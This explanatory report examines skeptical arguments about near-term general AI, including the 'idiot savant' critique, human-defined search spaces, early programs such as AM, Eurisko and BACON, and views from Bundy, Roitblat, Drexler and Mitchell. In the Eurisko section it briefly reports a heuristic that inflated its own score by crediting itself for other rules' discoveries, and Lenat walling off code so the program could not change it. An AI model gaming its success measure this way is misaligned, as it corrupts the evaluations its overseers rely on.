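# Expert skepticism about near-term general AI and the "idiot savant" critique of narrow systems

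## What the skeptics claim and the terms they use

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Some researchers expect it within a few years. Others, including people who have spent their careers building AI, think it is decades away. They often argue that even very strong systems are strong only at particular things. Several of them have compared such systems to "idiot savants", an obsolete and offensive medical term for people with one striking skill and severe disabilities in other areas.

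A chess computer is the usual example. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, the machine ran on 32 processors and evaluated 200 million chess positions a second. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, after winning the first game. In that game, a human surrogate sat across from Kasparov and made the computer's moves (NPR, 2026). Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, points out that Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and could not even move the pieces on a physical board.

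Deep Blue could not have played checkers or told a beginner why it had just given up a pawn. These limits matter more than its inability to move its own pieces, which takes sight and dexterity but which few people would count as intellectual work.

### The basic terms

A narrow system is built or trained for one kind of task and cannot do others. Deep Blue was one. Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, adds three more: Boss, the self-driving car that won a 2007 race organized by the US defense research agency DARPA; Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011; and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo also needed a person to move its pieces. The method behind a narrow system is not necessarily narrow. DeepMind used similar techniques to build programs for other board games, and IBM adapted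 Watson for healthcare and publishing, though on Bundy's account each of the resulting systems was still narrow.

"General AI" is harder to define, because authors set different standards for it. Bundy defines it as a machine that could perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". Taken literally, no individual human being would meet this standard, and a machine would fail it if even one person could do one task that the machine could not. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, are two of the best-known skeptics. According to Trujillo's *A phenomenological reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, they define general AI by what a system understands rather than what it can do, and tie it to "common sense" and "deep understanding". Common sense here includes a grasp of physical objects, of time, space and causality, and of what can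 and cannot plausibly happen. News reports often add independence, so that general AI becomes a machine that acts of its own accord.

So two people can agree completely about a system and still disagree about whether it is general AI. We can also learn little from a date for general AI until we know whose definition it is based on. The looser wording at the start, "roughly the full range", is less demanding than Bundy's and leaves open what, if anything, the machine understands.

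A search space is the set of candidate answers, and of moves between them, that a system can consider. In chess the candidates are positions on the board and the rules supply the moves. Some rough arithmetic shows why searching this space is hard. Suppose a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Then:

- after three moves by each side there are 30^6, or about 730 million, possible lines of play, which Deep Blue could get through in under four seconds at 200 million positions a second;
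- after four moves by each side there are 30^8, or about 656 billion, which would take it nearly an hour;
- after five moves by each side there are 30^10, or about 590 trillion, which would take it more than a month.

A chess game usually lasts far longer than five moves, so no machine of this kind could check every line to the end. Deep Blue skipped lines that could not affect its choice, stopped after a certain depth, and scored each position it had reached with a formula called the evaluation function. In 1996 many experts thought a champion still had the advantage in evaluating positions. The grandmaster Michael Rohde told NPR that the machine could see all the possibilities but had great difficulty judging whether one position was slightly better than another. Between the two matches, the IBM team wrote a more powerful evaluation function, improved the machine's endgame databases, and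 hired more grandmasters as advisers.

People supplied nearly everything that defined Deep Blue's problem, including the board, the legal moves, the test for winning, and much of the advice about which positions were promising. The machine searched through the positions. A Deep Blue a thousand times faster would have searched a thousand times as many positions, but still only in chess.

A timeline is an estimate of when general AI will arrive. It can be a single date, a range, or a set of probabilities over dates, which is the most informative of the three. For example, a forecaster might give general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. That forecaster can truthfully say both that general AI is probably more than twenty years away and that there is a 10% chance of it within about four years. A bare range such as "ten to a hundred years", which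 from December 2026 runs from 2036 to 2126, leaves out how much probability its author puts on the years before 2036, or on general AI never arriving.

### Where the label comes from

The phrase "idiot savant" is older than computing. Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, traces it to Édouard Séguin, a French physician and educator who had emigrated to the United States. In 1870, Séguin described "the useless protrusion of a single faculty, accompanied by a woeful general impotence". The savant researcher Darold Treffert notes in Scientific American's *Could Someone with Autism Be a Superstar Surgeon?* that the term was already in print when John Langdon Down, the doctor after whom Down syndrome is named, used it in 1887, though popular accounts often credit him with it. Down was lecturing in London about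 ten patients he had seen over thirty years. One boy could sing back the arias he had heard at the opera the night before, and another had memorized a long history of Rome and could recite it backward.

"Idiot" was then an accepted clinical term, which Treffert says meant a person with an IQ below 25. In 1988 Treffert proposed replacing "idiot savant" with "savant syndrome", and most writers on the condition have since adopted the new term.

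The old phrase was inaccurate as well as insulting. By Treffert's estimate, about a quarter of savants have an above-average IQ. Straus goes further and rejects the whole category, including "savant syndrome". Straus argues that most people called savants are autistic people who are good at something, and that their skill comes from the intense, focused interest common in autism rather than appearing despite a lack of intelligence. Straus's main examples are musicians. Thomas Wiggins, a pianist born into slavery in Georgia in 1849 and billed as "Blind Tom", had professional teachers throughout his career and practiced hard, yet he was famous for having had no training. His managers made money by exaggerating both his talent and his disability. In a 1985 experiment, psychologists played pieces by Grieg and Bartók to a young autistic man with low scores on intelligence tests and asked him to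 play them back. They found that his memory actively rebuilt the music rather than replaying it like a tape recorder.

These findings weaken the metaphor, at least as it applies to people. Calling a machine an "idiot savant" implies that its skill is mechanical and separate from understanding, which is a poor description of the original patients. That description might still fit machines, but only evidence about machines could support that claim.

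In their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis applied the phrase "idiot savant" to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Reviews brought the line to a wider audience. JPT's review, *The AI Delusion*, quotes the pair as calling deep learning "a kind of idiot savant, with miraculous perceptual abilities, but very little overall comprehension". As an example, the review describes how deliberate changes to a photograph's pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier label a van or a puppy as an ostrich. In an interview with InfoQ, Marcus and Davis made the same criticism without the metaphor, in a form that is more useful because it can be tested. They said that deep learning often works very well when there is an immense amount of training data and new cases are fundamentally similar to the old ones, but poorly when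 data is scarce or circumstances change.

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the founding work on neural networks, used the phrase four years later about a different sort of system. Futurism quotes Hinton as telling CBS News in 2023 that "ChatGPT is this kind of idiot savant" and that it "doesn't really understand about truth". The remark does not appear in CBS News' written report of the interview, *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past* (2023), so the quotation relies on Futurism's account of the longer conversation. Hinton complained that ChatGPT had learned from people who contradict one another and was trying to accommodate all of them, whereas a person tries to hold one consistent view of the world.

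The meaning of the comparison shifted between 2019 and 2023. Séguin had written of a single faculty, which describes Deep Blue well enough but not ChatGPT. By the time Hinton spoke, the CBS News report noted, chatbots were writing computer code and scoring well on advanced tests such as the bar exam. Critics could no longer object that the system did only one thing. They objected instead that it did many things without consistent understanding, a claim that is harder both to prove and to refute.

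"Savant critique" is a more neutral name for the "idiot savant" critique, and it drops an insult the argument doesn't need. In its basic form, the argument is that very high skill at some tasks, alongside weakness at others, is not evidence of general intelligence.

### Three claims that often get run together

Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, told CBS News in 2023 that today's technology does not "naturally" lead to general AI. Frosst then added, "I don't think we're close to that." The two remarks sound like one thought. But the first is about what a technology can become and the second is about how long something will take, and either could be true if the other were false. Skeptical writing is full of pairs like this. It helps to pull apart three claims in particular:

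1. Machines search only the spaces that people define for them.
2. Skill at many tasks is not general intelligence.
3. General AI is ten to a hundred years away.

This report calls these the search-space claim, the savant critique and the long timeline. The search-space claim is about how machines work. The savant critique, used here in the broad form needed to cover systems like ChatGPT, is about what machines' successes are evidence of. The long timeline is a forecast.

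A person can accept the search-space claim, that people must always set up a problem before a machine can solve it, but reject the savant critique and the long timeline. They would reject the savant critique if they thought that setting up problems is a small part of intellectual work and that a machine able to solve nearly any problem put to it would count as general AI. They would also reject the long timeline if they expected such a machine in five years.

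The savant critique is also independent of the skeptics' other claims. Marcus and Davis argue that deep learning fails when circumstances change, and this argument does not depend on who laid out the space of answers. A critic could accept that a machine had found an entirely new way to describe a mathematical problem without being given it, and still doubt that the machine could cope with an ordinary week in an unfamiliar office. The critique does not imply a particular timeline for general AI either. Hinton called ChatGPT an "idiot savant" in the same interview in which he shortened his own timeline.

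Some people who have held the long timeline were not skeptics. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the "singularity", the point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, would arrive around 2045. According to Bundy, Kurzweil based this prediction on Moore's Law (the steady growth in computing power) and on when machine speed and memory would rival the brain's. That reasoning does not require machines to be confined to spaces people define, or broad skill to fall short of intelligence.

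The claims partly support one another. If general AI must be able to set up problems for itself, and today's machines cannot, then today's machines are not general AI, however many tasks they master. But this does not establish when general AI will arrive. To conclude that it will take decades, a skeptic must also assume or argue that whatever is missing will be slow to find or build. Some skeptics argue that general AI needs at least one discovery that nobody has yet made (the missing-idea hypothesis), but even then the discovery could come next year. Bundy does not expect general AI soon, partly because he has lived through too many cycles of AI hype. That history is reasonable to weigh, but it is evidence about the record of past predictions, and it would be equally strong whatever today's systems lacked.

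None of the three claims implies that general AI is impossible. An argument that it is impossible in principle has to show that no machine of any design could ever do what human minds do, whereas the long timeline is a prediction that somebody will build one. The search-space claim would become an impossibility argument if "search only" were changed to "can only ever search", but evidence about existing machines cannot establish that stronger claim. Bundy rejects impossibility outright because he thinks that nothing in human cognition is beyond scientific understanding and that the ability to reproduce it artificially will surely follow. Marcus and Davis want AI research to explore approaches other than machine learning for their longer-term benefits, which suggests that they don't think the goal is out of reach either. The subheading of JPT's review, that AI "may never match the human brain",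 is much stronger than the criticism of deep learning quoted beneath it.

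## The argument that machines search only the spaces people define

The search-space claim rests on an account of what a problem is. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, developed it while building some of the first problem-solving programs in the 1950s. In their account, a problem has a start state, a set of moves that turn one state into another, and a goal test that identifies a solution. Solving it means finding a sequence of moves from the start state to a state that passes the test. Newell and Simon called a search space a "problem space".

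Chess fits this description easily, with the current position as the start state and checkmate as the test. Newell and Simon thought that human thinking fits it too. According to the design researcher Kees Dorst, their 1972 theory described problem solving by both people and artificial systems as taking place in a problem space. A skeptic who uses their vocabulary therefore has to object that people build the space and machines don't, since in their theory both search.

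### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions that a well-structured problem meets:

1. There is a definite test for a proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the start, the goal and every state the solver might consider on the way.
3. The space can also represent the moves, including illegal ones that the solver might want to think about.
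4. It can represent anything the solver might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

A problem is ill structured to the extent that it fails to meet the criteria for a well-structured problem. Simon's main example was designing a house. The architect starts with no definite test for a good design, and nobody could list in advance every structure and material the architect might consider (Simon's own list includes reinforced concrete, ice and camel hides). Even a detailed model of the building predicts its behavior badly. For example, Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

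Simon concluded that chess is well structured "in the small", over a single move, but ill structured over a whole game. A chess program such as Deep Blue has to choose its moves by an approximate score, which may not match its chances of winning. When the opponent does something unexpected, the program faces a different problem.

The General Problem Solver, an early program that Newell and Simon built with J. C. Shaw, shows how much preparation a machine could require. Before it could start, someone had to supply a test for the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, the moves and the conditions for using each, a list of possible differences between a state and the goal, and a table matching those differences to moves that reduced them. Simon acknowledged that most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only while someone is preparing them for a solver.

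Simon concluded that a program could handle ill-structured problems, though a skeptic could cite the first part of his argument. On Simon's account, an architect does not hold the whole problem in mind, but recalls a smaller one from memory, such as choosing a heating system, which is fairly well structured. Solving it brings up new requirements, which change the problem space, and the architect moves on to the next piece. A program could do the same if it combined a problem solver with a large memory that kept revising the problem space. Simon saw no reason to think this would require any concept "as yet uninvented and unknown".

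Simon's claim directly denies the missing-idea hypothesis, and it was only partly right. One system could handle both kinds of problem, as he said. But the systems that now write essays and computer programs came from training very large neural networks, not from giving the General Problem Solver a bigger memory, and that training needed several inventions that Simon did not have in 1973.

### Training a neural network as a search

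A neural network turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic, and its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is a search for good values for these parameters. Each state in the search is one setting of all the parameters, and the start state is usually random. Each move is a small adjustment to the parameters, and the test is a formula, called the objective, that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

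The usual way of choosing moves is gradient descent. Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². Training starts at w = 0, where the slope of the error is 2(0 − 3) = −6. Because the slope is negative, raising w will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the procedure subtracts 0.1 × (−6) from w, which gives w = 0.6. The next two steps take w to 1.08 and 1.464, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A large language model is trained the same way with billions of parameters or more, and its error formula measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

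People choose a network's arrangement (its architecture), training data and objective before training begins. Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist, based a general argument against today's AI on that fact in the 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. A TechTalks review of the book, *Why AI can't solve unknown problems*, quotes Roitblat as calling the representation the most crucial part of designing a learning system, and one that the designer chooses. Roitblat applied the argument to deep learning too, in which a network is supposed to learn its own representations, because the network's structure determines which ones it can form. The review also quotes Roitblat on several proposed improvements, including networks that learn without labeled examples: "They all still involve navigating within a pre-structured space."

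The argument has some merit even for systems that learn by trial and error. OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2, played a version its designers had simplified by cutting the number of available characters.

### Roitblat's "anthropogenic debt"

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, extends the argument to large language models and gives the human contribution a name, "anthropogenic debt". The paper lists 17 things that people supply:

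- for the network itself, the number of layers, their types, the connections between them, the activation functions (which set how each unit responds to its inputs), the number of attention heads (components that relate different parts of a text), the amount of text it can take in at once, and the scheme for turning words into numbers;
- for training, the data, the task, the regimen for each layer, the optimization method, the measures of progress, the human feedback, and the rules for using that feedback;
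- for use, the choice of problems, the prompt, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is.

Roitblat contrasts these with the machine's one contribution, adjusting parameters by gradient descent. Roitblat compares giving the machine credit for the result to crediting a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet.

Bongard problems, a kind of visual puzzle, illustrate Roitblat's argument. The solver sees two sets of six drawings and must say what all the drawings in the first set share and all those in the second lack. The feature could be almost anything. In 2018 a programmer, Sergii Kharagorgiev, got a neural network to handle some of these problems, but only after turning the open question into a multiple-choice one. The network saw five drawings from each set and chose which of two further drawings belonged with the first set. It had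 also trained on a million images built from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat attributes most of the intelligence on display to Kharagorgiev.

Roitblat's medical example is less convincing. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could consult a model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model that worked alone, while the physicians wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat infers that the difference in intelligence came from the people who wrote the prompts. Their prompts may well explain the difference in scores. But although a prompt written in advance can guide how a model sets out its reasoning, it can't supply a particular patient's diagnosis.

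The count of 17 to 1 proves little by itself. It gives the number of attention heads the same weight as the training data, and it counts the setting of billions of parameters as one item. Engineers can also automate several of the choices, such as the number of layers, by having a program try many versions and keep the best. Roitblat could answer that somebody still had to define which versions to try. The training data is the most important item on the list, because it contains much of what people have already worked out about how to describe the world. But human thinkers also rely on earlier work. Einstein found a new relation between mass and energy using algebra and concepts that he had not invented.

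Roitblat's argument in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* about what machines cannot add to what they are given relies on a distinction between path problems and insight problems. In a path problem, the solver is given the start, the goal and the moves, and can usually tell whether it is getting closer. In an insight problem, the solver has none of these, and the solution becomes easy only after the solver has described the problem in a new way. In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and the solver must work out how many to take out to be sure of a matching pair. Many educated people start working with the ratio, but the answer is three whatever the ratio, because there are only two colors.

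Roitblat argues that current models can report the solutions to insight problems that people have solved and written about, but could not solve one that has no known answer. A correct answer to a famous puzzle therefore shows very little. More generally, one cannot tell from a test score how the system achieved it. Inferring general intelligence from success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a system that had been given the answers would also succeed.

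This warning is fair for published puzzles but weaker as a general rule. Success can be good evidence for an explanation without logically proving it, especially when the main rival explanation is memory and there was nothing to memorize, as with an insight problem that has no published answer. Roitblat's claim about such problems was a prediction, and the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026 are strong evidence against it.

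Roitblat argues that general AI needs inventions and discoveries that nobody has yet made and that may never come, but does not say it is impossible. This is a version of the missing-idea hypothesis without a long timeline, because Roitblat also considers the timing of these discoveries very hard to predict and allows that general intelligence may be only a small step away once they arrive.

### The mutilated checkerboard

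A good illustration of an insight problem is a puzzle the philosopher Max Black published in 1946. Thirty-two dominoes, each the size of two squares, will cover the 64 squares of a checkerboard. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares?

The obvious approach is to lay dominoes one by one. The full board can be tiled in 12,988,816 ways, which gives some idea of the scale of the task. The mutilated board has no tilings, so a program using this approach must reach a dead end on every branch before it can report failure. An arrangement with only two squares left uncovered is no closer to success than an empty board.

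The alternative is to look at the colors. Each domino covers two adjacent squares, which always have different colors, so 31 dominoes must cover 31 squares of each color. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work.

The coloring argument also works for bigger boards without getting longer. A 10-by-10 board has 258,584,046,368 tilings, about 20,000 times as many as the ordinary one, and the search by trial grows accordingly. Simon had already made the general point that a problem that takes too much computation in its original space may be easy for a solver that can use knowledge from another one.

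Some methods, though, fall between blind trial and sudden insight. The board can be represented as a set of points, one for each square, with a line joining any two points whose squares share an edge. The puzzle is then whether all the points can be paired off along the lines. Jack Edmonds published an efficient algorithm for pairing problems of this kind in 1965, and a computer running it would solve the checkerboard puzzle almost instantly without any notion of color. Somebody still has to think of representing the board this way, but the same representation works for thousands of other problems, so a machine that already had it stored would need far less ingenuity to solve this one.

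Roitblat borrows a metaphor from a 1990 paper by Craig Kaplan and Simon, in which someone is looking for a diamond in a huge dark room. The person can grope around the floor, or stop looking for the diamond for a while and look for the light switch. Roitblat argues that today's models can do either if people design them to, but cannot switch between the two on their own. The metaphor also supports Simon's side, because looking for the light switch is itself a search, through ways to describe the problem rather than through answers. The real disagreement is over whether a machine can carry out that second search.

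### AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, then a young computer scientist, tried to build machines that could define their own search spaces. His first program, AM, started with some elementary concepts about sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for deciding what looked interesting. It represented each concept as a small piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code of old ones, eventually rediscovering arithmetic.

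AM's progress then stalled. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute AM's power to the large body of heuristics it started with, and its limits to its inability to discover strong new ones for the fields it opened up. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, adds an explanation that bears directly on the search-space claim. Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, so small random changes to Lisp code that expresses a mathematical idea often produce another worthwhile one. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to heuristics, the results were almost always useless. Lenat also discounted AM's rediscovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the concept of a collection that can contain repeats, which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

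Lenat tried to fix this with his second program, Eurisko. It stored each heuristic in labeled parts, so that small changes were more likely to make sense, and it could study and modify its own heuristics. In one run it tried to generalize a rule by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new rule was no good, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one never to make that replacement in a heuristic's conditions.

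Eurisko's best-known success came in a tournament of the science-fiction war game *Traveller*, in which each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat estimated that each ship had about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten values each, which allows about 10^50 designs. Most entrants brought around 20 large, powerful ships. The game's designers had modeled the problem on a computer and concluded that this was best. Eurisko designed a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. It won the 1981 national tournament. The organizers changed the rules to close the loopholes it had found, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

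Lenat is unusually candid about his own share in Eurisko's win. He had added 146 concepts to the program by hand to describe the game. During its 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones. He afterward credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, later complained that nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed, which leaves outsiders with little besides Lenat's own estimates.

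Even so, the tournament shows that people can define a space without knowing what is in it. The game's designers wrote every rule but were wrong about the best fleet. Lenat thought Eurisko benefited from lacking common sense, because human players relied on ideas from real warfare that did not suit the rules.

Eurisko could even revise its own vocabulary in a small way. While it was designing computer chips, its single category for a device's "parts" became overcrowded, and it split the category into gates, doped regions and so on. But Lenat had written the rule that recommended splitting any category with about three times the average number of entries. People also had to control the standard of success. One new heuristic reached nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat eventually discovered that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable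 conjecture. To prevent this, he put some of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

Lenat described another limit in terms similar to Roitblat's. A program that experiments inside a simulation of Newton's physics may rediscover Newton's laws, but it will not discover Einstein's.

### The charge of pre-digested problems

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made a similar criticism of a wider group of programs. One target was BACON, a series of programs begun in the late 1970s that searched tables of numbers for scientific laws. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that one version rediscovered forms of several laws, including Kepler's third law of planetary motion, using a few simple heuristics for spotting constants and trends.

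That law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. With D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years, the values are 1.524 and 1.881 for Mars, and 5.20 and 11.86 for Jupiter. A program that multiplies and divides the two columns in simple combinations needs very little search to find that D³/P² is about 1 for every planet. But Kepler did not start with two clean columns, already knowing that they were the ones to compare. He had earlier tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting regular solids inside one another.

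*Salient Sentence Summary*, Harkness's selection of passages from the 1992 paper, includes its verdict that BACON works only on "hand-picked, pre-structured data". The paper accuses BACON's creators of unintentional hindsight. It makes a related complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that finds analogies by matching the parts of two descriptions. It argues that in each published example, somebody had written the descriptions in just the right way for the program to find the analogy.

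Chalmers and colleagues rejected the natural defense that one program can do the reasoning and another will someday supply the representations. They argued that perceiving a situation and thinking about it cannot be separated even in principle, because what counts as relevant depends on what you are trying to do. Their own model, Copycat, built its descriptions while it looked for an analogy. But it worked on short strings of letters, a miniature world that its creators had chosen for its simplicity. They had shown that a program could choose among descriptions during the search, but people had still supplied the materials for those descriptions.

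This criticism was right about the systems it was aimed at, and much of it also applies to the Bongard example. It applies less directly to a language model, which can accept a badly worded question that nobody has converted into a table. People still do preparatory work, but they do it during training, before anyone knows what the question will be.

### A space that contains every program

These critics all describe a regress. A person designs the search that a program uses to find the best move, and if a second program designs that search instead, a person still decides which designs it can consider. *Roadmap to Artificial General Intelligence* (Kim, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a talk in which Roitblat applies this argument to chess. Roitblat argues that people created the heuristics that guide a program through the tree of possible moves, and that searching a similar tree cannot explain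 how people invented them.

When people define a general-purpose programming language, they also define the space of all programs that can be written in it. That space contains every procedure a computer can carry out, including programs that invent representations, discard them and invent better ones. If a computer could reproduce the human ability to frame problems, a program for that is in the space too. Limiting a machine to this human-defined space therefore doesn't rule out anything a computer could do. A language model that can write and run code already has access to the same space, up to the limits of its memory and time.

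Roitblat does not argue that no computer could do what people do when they frame a problem, though that would be one way to resist.

The space of all programs is hard to search because it is so large. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that is, in one sense, optimal. Levin search runs every program side by side, halving a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length, and applies the goal test to each output. A program of L bits gets about 1/2^L of the time, so if it solves the problem in t steps, the search finishes within roughly 2^L × t steps. Levin search is therefore slower than any fixed method for solving a kind of problem by at most a constant factor, however large the problem becomes.

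The constant makes the search impractical for all but very short programs. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a million steps to find, which is trivial for a computer. A 100-bit program is only about 12 characters of ordinary text, shorter than most lines of code, but finding it takes at least 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. A computer that could perform 10^18 steps a second would need around 40,000 years, even if the program finished in a single step. If the program ran for a million steps, the search would take about 40 billion years, or roughly three times the age of the universe.

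The universal space refutes the search-space claim as stated, but it doesn't give anyone a practical route to general AI. It does provide a way to measure how much a good framing helps. Suppose a better programming language, or a hint about where to look, cuts the number of bits the searcher has to find blindly from 100 to 40. The same computer would get through 2^40 steps in about a millionth of a second. Lisp did something like this for AM by making useful mathematical ideas short and close together. The coloring argument does it for the checkerboard, and training on human writing does it for language models on an enormous scale. This is a better way to think about Roitblat's debt than a list of 17 items.

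The remaining objection is about efficiency. People have found good framings for unsolved problems without trying anything like 10^30 alternatives. A skeptic can reasonably ask whether machines can do the same with a practical amount of computation, starting from what they have learned and without a person supplying the decisive idea. François Chollet similarly emphasizes efficiency in his proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The answer can also be a matter of degree. Lenat reported that about one in 500 of the plausible chip devices that Eurisko examined was interesting, and judged that a rate of one in a billion would have put the task out of reach in the 1980s. Better heuristics or faster computers would make searches with lower success rates feasible.

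Levin search also needs a goal test that a machine can apply, so the skeptics' argument is stronger for some problems than for others. In formal mathematics, a proof checker provides the test, and finding a new framing depends on how much computation the search takes. Roitblat's other examples have no such checker. Venice could put up flood barriers, raise the city, or press for lower carbon emissions, and part of choosing among these is deciding what would count as success. A larger search does not help until a person or a machine has decided that.

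## The argument that mastery of many tasks is not general intelligence

Even a machine that set its own problems could be a savant if it did so only in mathematics. A machine could also do thousands of tasks well without convincing skeptics that it was generally intelligent. Some skeptics think intelligence is not a quantity that a machine can accumulate until it matches us. Others think task scores measure the wrong thing, however many tasks there are.

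### Intelligence in many dimensions

Bundy follows the philosopher Aaron Sloman in treating intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which AI systems occupy points unlike those of any animal. These systems tend to be very high on a few dimensions and at zero on the rest. Bundy thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that mice have a little of, people have a lot of, and machines are gaining, as predictions that AI will "pass" human intelligence usually do.

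Bundy worries that people infer a machine's other abilities from its skill at one task. A person who plays championship Go can probably also read a contract and plan a trip, so spectators expect a Go machine to be smart in other ways too. For the same reason, people may trust a medical program with a disease it wasn't built to handle. Bundy wants designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when they exceed them.

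Bundy describes a "Big Switch" that would send each task to the right program in a large collection of narrow ones, and reports that researchers generally consider this inadequate because people routinely combine several kinds of thinking in a single task. For example, a doctor deciding whether a patient is well enough to fly home might read a scan, notice that the patient is playing down the pain, remember a drug interaction and consider the length of the flight. The switch would have to send the whole question to one program, and no program in the collection does all of that. Programmers could not prepare for every combination either, since a thousand skills make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

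*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a more promising kind of collection. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that a whole system of AI services could be generally intelligent even if no single service was. The system would build broad abilities by combining focused ones. A Big Switch can only choose from a fixed list, but this system would also include "the service of developing new services", so it could make a new service when nothing in the collection could handle a task.

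This deals with gaps in the list better than with integration. Something still has to break the doctor's question into parts, realize that the patient's tone of voice affects how to read the scan, and combine the answers. A coordinator that could do this for any task would already have much of the general intelligence that the collection was meant to make unnecessary. Bundy could fairly object that Drexler has moved the hard part to the coordinator. But if somebody built the coordinator, the whole system would be general AI by any definition based only on what a system can do, even if most of its components were savants.

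Developers now train a single network on very broad data, and the same model can translate, summarize, write code and discuss a scan. It can also act as a coordinator, calling on search engines, calculators and copies of itself. Bundy expected that people would have to coordinate any coalition of narrow systems and notice when a task was beyond one of them. Language models now do much of the coordinating, but they are less reliable at detecting when a task is beyond them.

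Bundy also doubted that anyone would have much reason to build a general-purpose AI. Borrowing an analogy from Maggie Boden, a philosopher of AI, he argued that engineers could build ever more accurate artificial birds at ever greater cost, but airplanes and helicopters already let people fly. He therefore expected a "zoo" of diverse machines, each with the intelligence its task required. This economic argument has held up poorly for language work, because one expensive training run can produce a model that serves thousands of purposes. His forecast that areas of incompetence would shrink without disappearing has held up better, but a believer in imminent general AI could accept it too, since people also have areas of incompetence.

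### The first-step fallacy

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) disputes a related assumption, that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same point in a talk summarized in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report. According to that summary, people wrongly assume that progress in one domain of AI is ultimately progress toward AI that works in all of them. Journalists and companies had described Deep Blue, Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general AI.

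The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell repeats an analogy by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

A monkey that climbs a 20-meter tree does get closer to the moon, by about one part in 19 million of the distance. But it can climb no further than the top of the tree, and the people who eventually build a rocket will not use anything it learned. The analogy fits Deep Blue quite well on both points. A faster version would still have played only chess, and Deep Blue contributed little to today's language models.

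GPT-3, one of Mitchell's three examples of misplaced enthusiasm, looks like a real step, at least toward doing many things. OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT from the same family of models, and later systems gained much of their breadth from more training of broadly the same kind. Mitchell did leave open in 2021, though, whether larger networks and more data could produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

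Dreyfus was right that early success does not guarantee that a method will lead to general intelligence, but it does not follow that the method will fail. Predicting the outcome requires separate evidence about the problems that remain.

Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify common sense as the obstacle. Mitchell uses the term much as Marcus and Davis do, for things that even infants seem to grasp about the world, and adds the ability to form abstract concepts and make analogies. In 2021, Mitchell wrote that nobody yet knew how to capture these things in machines. The paper also lists things that people do without much thought but that had proved hardest for machines: making sense of what they see, holding a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Within two years, ChatGPT was holding conversations with millions of people. This shows that machines can learn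 to do some of the things people find easy without learning to do all of them, though it does not show that ChatGPT had an infant's grasp of objects.

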